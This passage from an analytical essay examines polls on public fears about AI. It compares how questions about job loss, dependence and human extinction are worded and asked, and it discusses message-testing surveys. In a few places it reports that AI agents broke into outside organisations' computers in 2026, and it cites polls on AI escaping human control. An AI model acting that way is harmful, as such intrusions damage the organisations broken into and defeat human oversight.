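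Agreement fell by more than 35 points between 2018 and 2020, but fear of robots probably did not fall that much. The 2020 wording no longer mentioned a family member and added a deadline, both of which make a statement harder to agree with. Cremaschi and colleagues accept that mentioning family probably inflated the 2018 result, and they also point to heavy media attention at the time. American polls show a difference in the same direction, with 53% fearing for someone in their household and 30% of workers concerned about their own job.

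The mention of a family member can't explain the whole pattern. The 2017 statement was about the entire economy, the level at which Americans are gloomiest, yet agreement was higher in 2018. Also, nobody chose "strongly disagree" in 2018, whereas more than 12% did in both 2020 and 2023. With thousands of interviews across 16 countries, that seems more likely to reflect a change in the answer options or in how the survey recorded answers than a change in opinion. The 2020 and 2023 results are the most comparable because the wording was almost the same, and the share who agreed hardly changed between them.

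Cremaschi and colleagues treat the four questions as conceptually equivalent in their statistical models. This introduces little error when they compare groups within one year, because everyone interviewed that year answered the same question. They found that people with less education were consistently more fearful. The Next Web's *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (2026) reports a similar result from a European Commission survey, in which fear of displacement was highest among younger, lower-income and less-educated workers.

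In the United States, the link between education and views of AI's effect on work seems to depend on whose jobs the question is about. Anthropic found that Americans with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 points more worried about job loss than those with a high school education or less. In the Reuters poll, fear that someone in the household could lose work was fairly even across education levels. But when Ipsos asked workers about their own jobs for Groundwork Collaborative, nearly half of those with a college degree thought AI would help them and improve their job, compared with one in five of those with a high school education or less.

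Educated Americans appear to be more worried than other Americans about jobs in general but more hopeful about their own. A single poll showing both patterns would be stronger evidence than the gap between 30% and 70% that people's worry about their own jobs is separate from their worry about the wider economy. For now, the comparison relies on three polls with different samples, and "will help me" is not quite the opposite of "may replace me".

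### Dependence, children and relationships

Questions about social disruption vary more than questions about jobs. Their most common subject is dependence on AI. On the Pew question in the table, 51% were extremely or very concerned about people's ability to do things on their own. In Anthropic's survey, 56% were worried about cognitive dependency, meaning that people become unable to think for themselves. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI.

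Worry about dependency on AI seems to be mainly about other people, or about the future. Anthropic asked respondents how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable the next day. About a fifth of those worried about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who weren't worried. People who already rely on AI may be the least worried about dependency, much as daily users were less worried about jobs.

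In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 64% of respondents said AI would do more harm than good in education, up from 54% a year earlier, and 27% said it would do more good than harm. The results don't show whether respondents were thinking of cheating, weaker writing, less contact with teachers or something else.

Researchers ask about relationships less consistently. The August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll listed AI replacing in-person relationships alongside job loss as a concern. McClain and Park note that adults under 30 largely think AI will make human connection harder to find. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, asked a more detailed question in a May 2024 survey of 1,330 American adults: how worried would they be if robots resembling "cute furry kittens" taught kindergarten children to read, and the children came to prefer talking to the robots over talking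 to other people?

Responses to that story show how people react to a vivid outcome, but almost nothing about whether they expect it. Another item from Palm and colleagues mentioned only that robots could become caregivers for the elderly, and fewer than 30% of respondents were very or extremely concerned. Some may have pictured a lonely patient with a machine for company, and others someone who would otherwise have had no carer.

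### The speed of job loss or its end result

Some people who worry about AI and jobs may object to how quickly jobs disappear, because workers need time to retrain and a company that shrinks slowly can wait for people to retire instead of laying them off. Others may object to an economy with fewer jobs, however gradual the change. Slower AI development would reduce the first harm but only postpone the second.

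Pollsters rarely ask whether people mind job losses themselves or how quickly they happen. Pew's question covers 20 years, Latinobarómetro's later questions cover 10, and Gallup's covers "the near future". The answers show whether respondents expect losses within that period, but not whether they would mind the same losses less if they came later.

The 2025 Ipsos question comes closest to measuring concern about lasting unemployment, because "permanently" rules out a short spell between jobs. But respondents might have been just as concerned about temporary unemployment, and Ipsos reports no matching question for comparison. In late May and early June 2026, YouGov asked people about a statement adapted from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI will change jobs in the same way as earlier technologies, and 54% agreed. People could agree with this without feeling reassured, because earlier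 technologies also caused hardship, as the power loom did for hand weavers.

No pollster seems to have published a question that separates concern about how fast AI eliminates jobs from concern about how many it eliminates. A poll could tell half of its sample that AI will eliminate one job in ten over three years, tell the other half that the same loss will take thirty years, and ask both how concerned they are. If the three-year group were much more concerned, speed itself would matter to people, and concern about disruption would be a plausible reason for wanting AI to slow down. If both groups were equally concerned, people would probably want protection from the job losses themselves, which a slowdown alone would not provide.

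## Poll questions about catastrophe and extinction

Elsey and Moss (2023), of the American research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimated in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* that only 4% of American adults in April 2023 thought AI was the most likely cause of human extinction. In June, Rethink Priorities (2023) estimated that 59% agreed with the statement by AI scientists and company heads that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Opinion can't have moved that far in two months. The polls asked for different judgments, and concern about catastrophe can look like a fringe view or a majority one depending on the question.

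The table has one question each on probability, worry, priority and rank among other threats, all from spring 2023. The worry figure comes from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023).

| Judgment | Question, in paraphrase | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | How likely is AI to cause human extinction in the next 10 years, and in the next 50? | Elsey and Moss, April, 2,444 adults | At least moderately likely: 9% for 10 years, 22% for 50 years |
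| Worry | How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | YouGov, April, 20,810 adults | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Priority | Should reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war? | Rethink Priorities, June, 2,407 adults | 59% agree, 26% disagree |
| Rank | Which of these is most likely to cause human extinction? | Elsey and Moss, April, 2,444 adults | 4% AI, 42% nuclear war |

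Rethink Priorities recruited volunteers through Prolific for both of its polls and dropped anyone who failed an attention check. Its percentages come from a statistical model that estimates how answers vary with age, education, party and other traits, then weights the results by each group's share of the American population. This corrects for a sample with too many graduates, for instance, but not for the possibility that people who join online panels are more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education.

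### Probability

The time limit in a poll question strongly affects how many people call extinction likely. In Elsey and Moss's poll, the share who thought it at least moderately likely more than doubled when the period grew from 10 years to 50. They also cite a YouGov poll from about the same time that set no time limit. In that poll, 17% said extinction from AI was very likely and 27% said it was somewhat likely, though some respondents may have been thinking of the distant future.

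The answer options probably matter too. A person with a faint suspicion about AI could have chosen "slightly likely" in Elsey and Moss's survey, which doesn't count towards their 22%, or "somewhat likely" in YouGov's, which counts towards its 44%.

In June, Rethink Priorities asked people for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of people said there was no chance, but half gave a figure above 15%. A minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 26%. A journalist could report the public's estimate as 1%, 15% or 26% without misquoting the poll. The median of 15% is the least misleading of the three, though it doesn't show how widely people disagree.

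These answers suggest much more alarm than those from April, when 66% of people chose "not at all likely", probably for the 10-year period. The longer period explains some of the change. People may also call a 5% chance "not at all likely", and Rethink Priorities warns that respondents may not have grasped exactly what their percentages meant.

People might also hide their real view for fear of sounding unhinged or naive. To check for this, Elsey and Moss asked respondents to guess what share of Americans thought extinction within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13% and the average 18%, but only 9% of respondents said they thought this themselves. Some may have hidden their fears, but it is just as possible that they overestimated how alarmed others were.

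Other results suggest that people use the word "likely" loosely. Android Central (2025) reported on an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo, under a headline that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. In the same survey, 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. If a majority also thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, at least one respondent in ten thought both outcomes likely. The two views are compatible, since AI could destroy humanity without surpassing human intelligence. But many of these respondents probably meant that each scenario sounded plausible, and had not weighed one against the other.

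### Worry

YouGov has asked the same question about the end of the human race since April 2023, so its polls are the best record of how concern about catastrophe has changed. YouGov repeated the question in November 2023, and MarketingProfs, a trade publication, reported a result from late 2024. The 2026 figures come from YouGov (2026).

| Date | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total | Sample |
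|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 19% | 27% | 46% | 20,810 |
| 20 November 2023 | 18% | 25% | 43% | 1,989 |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | not reported | not reported | 36% | 1,110 |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 18% | 27% | 45% | 1,099 |

Concern fell by about ten points and then recovered. YouGov (2025) noted the recovery in mid-2025, when the total concerned had reportedly risen from 37% in March to 43%. Both changes are larger than chance alone would usually produce in samples of this size. By spring 2026, though, concern was no higher than three years earlier. The share who were not sure grew from 13% to 18%, but among people who gave a view, 53% were concerned in April 2023 and 54% in April 2026.

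Answers would probably have changed more if people were tracking the technology itself, which advanced a great deal in those three years. The April 2023 poll came within two weeks of the open letter calling for a pause, so its results may reflect a burst of publicity about extinction that had faded by late 2024. This is a guess, since YouGov did not ask people what they had read.

Answers about being "concerned" can reflect how likely or severe people think a harm is, as well as how much they worry about it. Elsey and Moss therefore asked separately how much people worried, in their daily lives, about the negative effects of AI on themselves and society. They estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all and fewer than 10% worried a lot. Although their question covered every kind of harm from AI, they found far less worry than YouGov found about extinction alone.

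The 46% therefore seems closer to the share of Americans who say the possibility of extinction troubles them when a pollster raises it, and doesn't mean that nearly half were anxious about it. However, the daily-life question sets a high bar. People may not worry much about nuclear war day to day either, and Elsey and Moss had no comparable figure for other issues.

Naming AI may itself add to concern. In another survey, YouGov asked how concerned people were that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were very or somewhat concerned, slightly fewer than the 45% for AI. The figure for technology in general should be at least as high, because anyone who fears that AI will end humanity should also fear that some technology will. The difference is small enough to be chance, but people may also find extinction easier to imagine when given a particular cause.

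### Priority and rank

Most Americans can want extinction risk from AI to be a priority (59%) even if few rank AI as the most likely cause of extinction (4%). Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that nuclear war will wipe out humanity this century, a 5% chance that climate change will, and a 2% chance that AI will. She would pick nuclear war as the most likely cause. She would also agree that reducing the risk from AI should be a global priority alongside nuclear war, because a 2% chance of everyone dying is still worth preventing. If all Americans thought as she does, everyone would agree with the statement and no one would rank AI first.

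The 4% who named AI as the most likely cause of extinction are not the only Americans who take the danger seriously. Only 8% in the same poll named a pandemic, but that doesn't mean the other 92% want governments to ignore pandemics. If the April and June samples represent the same public, at least 55 of the 59 percentage points came from people who thought something other than AI was more likely to end humanity.

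The 59% figure has a different weakness, because people could agree with the statement without accepting higher taxes, slower technology or less attention to another problem. Rethink Priorities cautions that people who agree with it may not back specific policies to carry it out. In the same June poll, 68% said they worried about the negative effects of AI a little at most. At least 27% of the public must therefore think preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority while hardly worrying about AI from day to day.

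The wording of the answer options made little difference. Rethink Priorities also asked whether people supported or opposed the statement, and 58% supported it and 22% opposed it.

The share of people who name AI as a likely cause of extinction depends on how many causes they can choose. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) let 1,128 adults choose up to three, and 16% included robots or AI. That is four times Rethink Priorities' figure, but AI still came fifth, after nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). Rethink Priorities found that people in Britain were also much less concerned about AI than about nuclear weapons or climate change, though AI was not "a wholly niche issue".

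AI's ranking also depends on what people think of everything else on the list, so it can rise without anyone becoming more afraid of AI. In YouGov's poll, 18% of Republicans chose AI, compared with 12% of Democrats. The gap in that one poll could be chance, but Elsey and Moss found one in the same direction in 2023, when 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats put AI first. These gaps don't show that Republicans fear AI more. In YouGov's poll, 56% of Democrats used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, which left Democrats with fewer choices for AI.

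### Why some people reject the extinction statement

Rethink Priorities later asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the statement, which the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had published, and invited them to explain their answer in their own words. Its analysis, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, groups the explanations from the 342 who disagreed into themes, and an explanation could count under more than one.

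| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems are more important | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common objection was to the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics. One person wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad." Others thought climate change was more urgent. These people rejected a claim about relative importance, and some might still support action on AI. The comparison was presumably meant to present the danger as serious, but it gave people a reason to disagree that had little to do with AI.

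Fewer than a quarter of those who disagreed said that AI would not cause extinction. Others may have believed this without writing it down, as David Moss of Rethink Priorities pointed out when a reader took the figure as the share of all people who dismiss the risk. The June poll gives a better idea, because 26% disagreed with the statement but only 13% put the chance of extinction at zero, so at least half of those who disagreed thought there was some chance.

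Some respondents who dismissed extinction were worried about AI for other reasons. One thought governments using AI on their own citizens were a much greater danger to people than rogue AI. Another said AI was an issue because it could be used for harm, though not for physical harm or extinction. These respondents were concerned about immediate harms but not about catastrophe. We would expect some people to hold this combination of views if the two concerns are separate dimensions, but a few written comments can't show how common it is.

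Many people also gave "not yet" as their whole answer, without explaining why a danger that may be years away needs no attention now. One said that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't reliably transcribe text messages. People who reasoned like this in 2023 might answer differently after using the AI systems of 2026, but people who put climate change first have less reason to.

Among those who disagreed, 43.3% of the younger half mentioned other priorities, the most common objection, compared with 27.8% of the older half. Rethink Priorities had not predicted this difference and did not weight the sample to match the population, so the finding needs confirming. People may also have thought of their reasons only after they had answered.

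### Likelihood and impact

A 2018 survey avoided several of these problems by asking about likelihood and impact separately. The political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults about 15 global risks. Each person considered only some of the risks, estimating the chance that each would happen and then rating its impact from 0 to 4. The table shows the average ratings for six of the risks.

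| Risk | Likelihood | Impact (0–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters | 69% | 2.87 |
| Cyber attacks | 68% | 2.85 |
| Failure to address climate change | 56% | 2.25 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 49% | 3.04 |
| Harmful consequences of synthetic biology | 45% | 2.33 |
| Harmful consequences of AI | 45% | 2.29 |

AI tied with synthetic biology as the least likely of the 15 risks, and only climate change had a lower impact rating. It is better to ask about likelihood and impact separately because the answers can differ. People thought weapons of mass destruction were less likely than almost any other risk but gave them the highest impact rating.

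The climate results are another reason for caution about the rankings. Climate change ranked second to nuclear war as a cause of extinction in 2023, but in 2018 it had the lowest impact rating of all 15 risks. The 2018 item was worded "failure to address climate change," and many people may have pictured a failed treaty rather than climate change itself.

"Harmful consequences of AI" is even vaguer. It could cover biased hiring software and mass unemployment as well as extinction, and the average impact rating, a little above the middle of the scale, suggests most people weren't thinking of extinction. Zhang and Dafoe separated likelihood from impact, as Hoes and Gilardi did six years later, but their 45% is a poor baseline for concern about catastrophe because they didn't separate catastrophe from disruption.

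### Wordings that don't require a catastrophe

Many newer questions are similarly ambiguous. A "threat to civilization" could mean a war that kills billions or a generation that stops reading books. People who want AI to "stay under human control" may fear a machine that nobody can switch off, or they may want a person to decide their mortgage application. AP-NORC's respondents could have meant either when they rated human control as a goal for government.

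In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 80% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about "a decline of human oversight in decision-making", compared with 45% for the end of the human race. Most of the people concerned about oversight probably had ordinary decisions in mind, such as who gets a job or a loan, so treating their answers as fear of losing control of AI would greatly overstate concern about catastrophe.

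More people also say they are worried when a question about human survival is worded more softly. In early 2023, Monmouth University asked how worried people were that AI machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race", and 55% were very or somewhat worried. That was nine points more than in YouGov's April poll, which asked about AI causing the end of the human race. A person may consistently worry about a threat to human existence but not about the end of the human race, because a threat doesn't always lead to the outcome.

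The word "risk" is even vaguer. The research firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes this as about two-thirds warning of "moderate risk", but only 26% chose that answer. Somebody who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could reasonably call that a significant risk, because the outcome is so bad, and still tell The Argument's pollsters that extinction is unlikely. This may be why 63% saw at least a moderate risk in September, while only 27% of voters had called extinction likely in early summer.

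A CBS News poll in September 2026 found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that even more worry that people will use the models to harm others. A Quinnipiac University poll later that month also found more worry about people using AI to do harm than about AI acting on its own. Asking about the two separately is useful because it keeps fraudsters and hostile governments out of the question about AI acting alone.

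Asking whether people worry more about AI causing harm on its own or through misuse doesn't separate catastrophe from lesser harm. A driverless car that hits a pedestrian has harmed someone on its own, while a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus could cause a catastrophe through misuse. To measure concern about catastrophe, a pollster would have to state the scale of the harm as well as its source. Although more people worry about misuse, they may still worry about extinction, since misuse is one of the ways they may expect it to happen.

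### After the intrusions of summer 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had broken into the computers of outside organisations. If events can change public concern about catastrophe, these should have. There is some evidence that they did, but it is weak because most later polls used new questions rather than repeating earlier ones.

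On 30 September, Quinnipiac University reported that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. That is 28 points higher than YouGov's total in the spring, but Quinnipiac's "potential threat" is weaker than YouGov's "cause the end of the human race". Quinnipiac also polls by telephone, and some people may express more concern to an interviewer than in an online survey. These differences could account for much of the gap even if nobody changed their mind between the polls.

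YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, apparently published in September 2026, compares the latest answers to the same question with those from 2023. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Unless moderates became less concerned, the share of all Americans who are concerned must now be higher than in 2023. That share was still about the same in early April 2026 as in 2023, so at least some of the rise probably came after April.

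That timing fits the intrusions, but The Blaze notes that current and former Anthropic employees were also warning in September that AI could kill everyone, and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown. Conservatives also heard about the intrusions, but their answers did not change. Liberals may have reacted to the politics of AI as much as to the incidents, particularly because President Trump was resisting a slowdown. YouGov could test this by publishing monthly results by ideology, which would show whether liberals became more concerned before or after July.

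## Surveys that make people compare the two kinds of harm

In September 2026, AP-NORC asked Americans to rate the government's goals for AI one at a time. Labow reports that about 8 in 10 called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and about 8 in 10 said the same of protecting American workers. If exactly 80% gave each goal one of those ratings, at least 60% did so for both. Because nobody had to choose between them, we can't tell which goal people would pick if a policy served only one.

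Democrats and Republicans rated both goals similarly. They also gave similar ratings to promoting technological innovation, which may conflict with either goal. They differed more over limiting environmental harm and competition with other countries. Separate ratings can therefore reveal disagreement when some people have a reason to call a goal unimportant, but few have a reason to say that about human control or workers.

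A question that allows only one answer gives a clearer ranking. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 people in Germany to choose the main focus for governing AI. Human control and supervision came first with 45.3%, ahead of transparency (13.0%), data protection (11.7%) and social and ecological well-being (9.3%). This is good evidence that Germans put human control ahead of data protection. But protecting jobs was not an option, so people who cared most about work had to choose something else, such as well-being, and the survey doesn't show whether Germans put human control ahead of jobs.

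The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants to make responsible AI a public priority, has asked people both to rate their worries about AI separately and to choose between them. *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) reports its June 2025 survey of more than 10,000 people, about 2,000 each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) says that 57% of respondents to this survey were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. It also cites various polls, including Seismic's, in which around 60% were concerned about losing control of AI. When people rate each worry separately, about as many seem to be concerned about loss of control as about job loss.

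When Seismic asked people to compare AI with other problems, they ranked it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. GZERO Media (2026) reports on a newer Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. AI may have become more salient in the year between the two polls, but asking about the next five years probably also raised its ranking, because people expect AI to matter more in future. By comparison, 6% of American voters named AI when The Argument let them choose two issues.

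People can also rank AI low as a problem and still expect it to worsen the problems they rank high. In a survey in Sweden by the think tank Futurion (2026), conducted with Seismic, people named war and terrorism, and crime and violence, as the biggest problems in society, and expected AI to make both worse. They were most pessimistic about AI's effect on disinformation and unemployment, and worry about unemployment was more widespread than in the five countries Seismic surveyed in 2025.

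### How MaxDiff works

In October 2025, Seismic used MaxDiff to make Americans choose between messages about different harms. In a MaxDiff survey, a respondent sees a few messages from a longer list, picks the most and least compelling, then repeats this with another few. The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as least compelling from the number of times they picked it as most compelling, then divide by the number of times it appeared. Scores range from −1 to +1. For example, if a message appears 100 times and people pick it as most compelling 40 times and least compelling 10 times, it scores (40 − 10) / 100 = 0.30.

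The table gives an invented example in which the same four messages appear together 100 times.

| Message | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 0.30 |
| B | 30 | 20 | 0.10 |
| C | 20 | 25 | −0.05 |
| D | 10 | 45 | −0.35 |

Each answer contains one best and one worst, so the four scores add up to zero. Trippenbach and colleagues don't give a formula for their scores, but they say an average of zero means that people picked messages as best and worst about equally often, which fits this method.

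Each MaxDiff answer provides a lot of information. If someone sees messages A, B, C and D and picks A as best and D as worst, we know how they rank every pair except B and C. MaxDiff also prevents people from calling everything important, as they could in the AP-NORC poll, and the results don't depend on how generous or harsh someone is with ratings.

But these surveys don't measure how concerned people are. Suppose that, on a scale of 10, a woman would rate messages about jobs, children, weapons and extinction at 10, 9, 8 and 7. Her neighbour, who hardly cares about AI, would rate them 4, 3, 2 and 1. Both would always pick jobs as best and extinction as worst, even though she is more alarmed by extinction than he is by anything on the list. A negative score means that people preferred the other messages, but it doesn't measure how much they disliked this one.

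### Seismic's test of 18 messages

Seismic surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. It recruited them through five online panels and weighted the results by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting their local representative. They wrote three messages of similar length on each of six themes. Every respondent answered 15 questions, each with four messages chosen at random from the 18, so each message appeared about 3,500 times.

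| Theme | Result | Where it did relatively well |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest score | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | Also high, and the most consistent across its three messages | People aged 65 and over, and women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters and the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | More often picked as least persuasive | Ages 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More often picked as least persuasive | Ages 35 to 44 |
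| Existential risk | Lowest score | Ages 18 to 24, where it came fourth |

Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six themes among the youngest adults. No group put it near the top, but the paper's abstract overstates the result by calling it the lowest theme "across all demographics".

The test included another catastrophic theme besides existential risk, weapons of mass destruction, and messages about it did better than those on inequality and mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues think worries about global security at the time probably raised its score. That may be right, but people who respond to a familiar weapon are not indifferent to mass death. The test is better evidence that messages about existential risk do badly than that people are indifferent to catastrophe in general.

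The mental health theme had only three messages, so a single one could change its average substantially. Seismic's worst-performing message on that theme was "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average rose to zero. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a message's theme matters more than its style, and the consistent results for the messages about children support them. But they acknowledge that they could test only a few of the many possible messages. A different sentence about extinction might have done noticeably better, though probably not well enough to overtake the messages about jobs.

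It is also unclear how well the answers predict action. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own work as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Yet messages about jobs scored highest when people had to say what would move them to act. Those scores measure only what people said, because nobody counted actions such as signatures or letters.

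### What a low score can mean

Someone very worried about extinction could still rank messages about it last because she feels helpless. A petition seems a reasonable response to layoffs or to a chatbot that harms children, but it may seem useless against human extinction, especially to someone who takes that danger seriously. Seismic could have checked this by asking respondents how worried they were about each theme and, separately, whether they thought public pressure would help.

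Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that people defend themselves against reminders of death by avoiding or rejecting them. If so, people may turn away from an extinction message because it frightens them, and its low score would not show that the public is unconcerned about extinction. They admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that people react this way to messages about AI.

The scores also don't show whether the same people worry about jobs and extinction. In MaxDiff, one theme can score higher only if others score lower. With six themes, if each theme's scores vary equally from person to person, the correlations between themes must average −0.2, whatever people feel. Two concerns could therefore show a weak negative correlation even if nearly everyone who held one also held the other.

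Seismic's June survey has slightly better evidence on that question. Seismic used answers to 15 questions about AI and society to sort people into 20 groups, then focused on those that were both concerned about AI and likely to take civic action. Many of the deepest worries in one group, the Tech-Positive Urbanites, were about their own jobs and finances. Another group, the World Guardians, felt their jobs were less vulnerable but worried about AI decisions in warfare (57%) and politics (54%). We would expect this if worry about one's own job and worry about wider dangers were separate dimensions. But Seismic chose these groups because they were unusual, and the World Guardians also worried about job loss in general, so the contrast may be much weaker in the rest of the population.

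### Likelihood and personal risk in Germany

People may also rank extinction messages last because they don't believe them. The German survey by Brauner and colleagues makes this plausible, because it asked separately how likely and how risky each outcome was. Each participant rated 15 of 71 statements about what AI will do within 10 years, using six-point scales that the researchers converted to run from −100 to +100. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers with those of 119 academic AI experts. The table gives average ratings for four of the statements.

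| In 10 years, AI... | Likelihood, public | Risk, public | Likelihood, experts | Risk, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys many jobs | +45.7 | +48.7 | +56.5 | +46.4 |
| threatens my professional future | −17.8 | +15.1 | −28.0 | −13.3 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18.1 | +57.2 | −24.2 | +43.9 |
| destroys humanity | −19.8 | +42.3 | −76.0 | +30.7 |

The public thought AI was likely to destroy many jobs and unlikely to destroy humanity, and their ratings of likelihood differed by more than 65 points. Their ratings of risk differed by only 6 points, which could easily be chance with about 230 people rating each statement. Hoes and Gilardi found a similar pattern among Americans. If Seismic's respondents thought the same way, many may have passed over the extinction messages because they found them hard to believe. This is only a plausible explanation, because the German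 survey was earlier and in another country.

The risk ratings are hard to interpret. Participants rated risk "for yourself personally", and the destruction of humanity would kill all of them, yet they rated it less risky than AI administering justice, which scored +64.6. Some may have given extinction a lower risk rating because they thought it improbable. But participants can't generally have rated risk that way, because likelihood and risk were barely related across the 71 statements, with a correlation of 0.15 that could be due to chance. Brauner and colleagues say their method captures quick, intuitive reactions, and many participants probably just marked how unpleasant each statement sounded.

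Answers about loss of control make it harder to claim that the public considers catastrophe remote. On average, Germans thought it more likely than not that humans would be unable to control AI within 10 years, and rated this the riskiest of the four outcomes. But as with other questions about human control, many may have been thinking of something well short of a catastrophe.

The Germans also saw much less risk to their own work than to other people's. They thought AI was about as unlikely to threaten their own professional future as to destroy humanity. Some of this must be because 22.5% of the sample had retired. But the pattern resembles the American one, in which many more people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs than worry about their own job.

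The experts saw a much bigger difference in likelihood between job destruction and extinction than the public did. They rated the destruction of jobs slightly more likely than the public did, and the destruction of humanity far less likely. Brauner and colleagues recruited the 119 experts through personal networks and email invitations, most worked in Germany, and only about 25 rated each statement. With such a sample, small differences mean little, but the 56-point gap between experts and the public on the destruction of humanity is harder to dismiss.

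### Which message to use

The dispute over messages is mostly about how to get political action, and people on both sides may be equally worried about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues take the danger seriously and want policies that reduce it. They argue that campaigners should start with jobs, children, mental health and relationships, because three years of prominent warnings about extinction have not produced a mass movement. They had reason to favour this conclusion before they tested it, since they want to mobilise the public and Seismic had already published a report on how to do it.

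Besides the avoidance of death, they give two psychological reasons. People underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself sounds unrealistic. People also engage more with things they can relate to their own lives. A parent can easily imagine a child becoming dependent on a chatbot, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues show that Google searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they rose alongside news about suicides linked to AI. This suggests that a concrete tragedy can draw attention to regulation, but the rise was brief and doesn't show that a lasting political movement has formed.

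The plan is for everyday worries to lead to rules that also guard against catastrophe. A law prompted by a suicide could require companies to test AI systems before release, pay for independent audits, accept liability for harm and protect whistleblowers, and regulators could then use the same powers against larger dangers. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this with environmental policy, in which separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy became one political cause. They concede that the campaign could end with measures such as age limits for chatbots. That is a serious weakness, because age limits would do nothing about an AI system that escapes human control, and voters who had heard only about chatbots would have no reason to demand broader rules.

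People who want to state the extinction message directly reply that how audiences receive it depends on how the speaker delivers it. They argue that a nervous speaker invites the audience to find extinction absurd, while one who treats it as a sensible concern and stays relaxed about disagreement lets people voice their real objections. Seismic's test couldn't measure this because respondents read isolated sentences and had nobody to ask questions. The argument is more persuasive for conversations and speeches than for petitions and advertisements, where campaigners usually have only a sentence or two.

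Public First's poll gives the direct approach some support. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that loss of human control was among the most common fears in the poll, alongside job displacement and misuse, and that many respondents described AI "taking control" as a major source of anxiety. These people started worrying about control without a campaign about jobs, though they may not be willing to sign a petition about it.

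Both sides can cite the climate movement. One commenter on *The sorry state of AI x-risk advocacy*, an online post about campaigns against existential risk ("x-risk"), points out that climate activists convinced much of the public of a catastrophic risk. Another comment on the post has a blunter message for AI, "It's going to take your job, personally". But climate activists could point to floods, fires and heatwaves, so their success doesn't prove that people will act on a catastrophe with no visible early signs.

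Others object to the extinction message because of its consequences. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, written after a violent attack that AI safety groups condemned, criticizes a community focused on existential risk for raising the alarm before it had built a broad coalition, which left frightened and angry people with no political movement to join. And if campaigners persuade the public that extinction is close and several years pass without a disaster, people may stop listening just as the most dangerous systems arrive. Campaigners who warn about jobs run a similar risk if mass unemployment doesn't follow, though they can usually point to somebody who has already lost work.

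Trippenbach and colleagues' point about personal experience was probably stronger in October 2025, when they tested their messages, than it is now. Back then, a warning about AI acting outside human control referred mostly to films and forecasts. Since the intrusions of summer 2026, campaigners can name the companies whose AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. The intrusions were far less serious than extinction, but they really happened, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with a message that mentions them.

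## Whether the two concerns rise and fall together

To find out whether people who fear for jobs also fear a catastrophe, researchers have to ask the same person about both. Two studies that did this seem to contradict each other. In *Study Report*, published by the website Clearer Thinking, Travis M. found that answers about 16 AI concerns mostly reflected one general level of concern. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that existential and immediate risks are distinct. Both can be right, because a factor analysis can show one very strong factor even when people hold two separate attitudes.

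### Sixteen concerns and one strong factor

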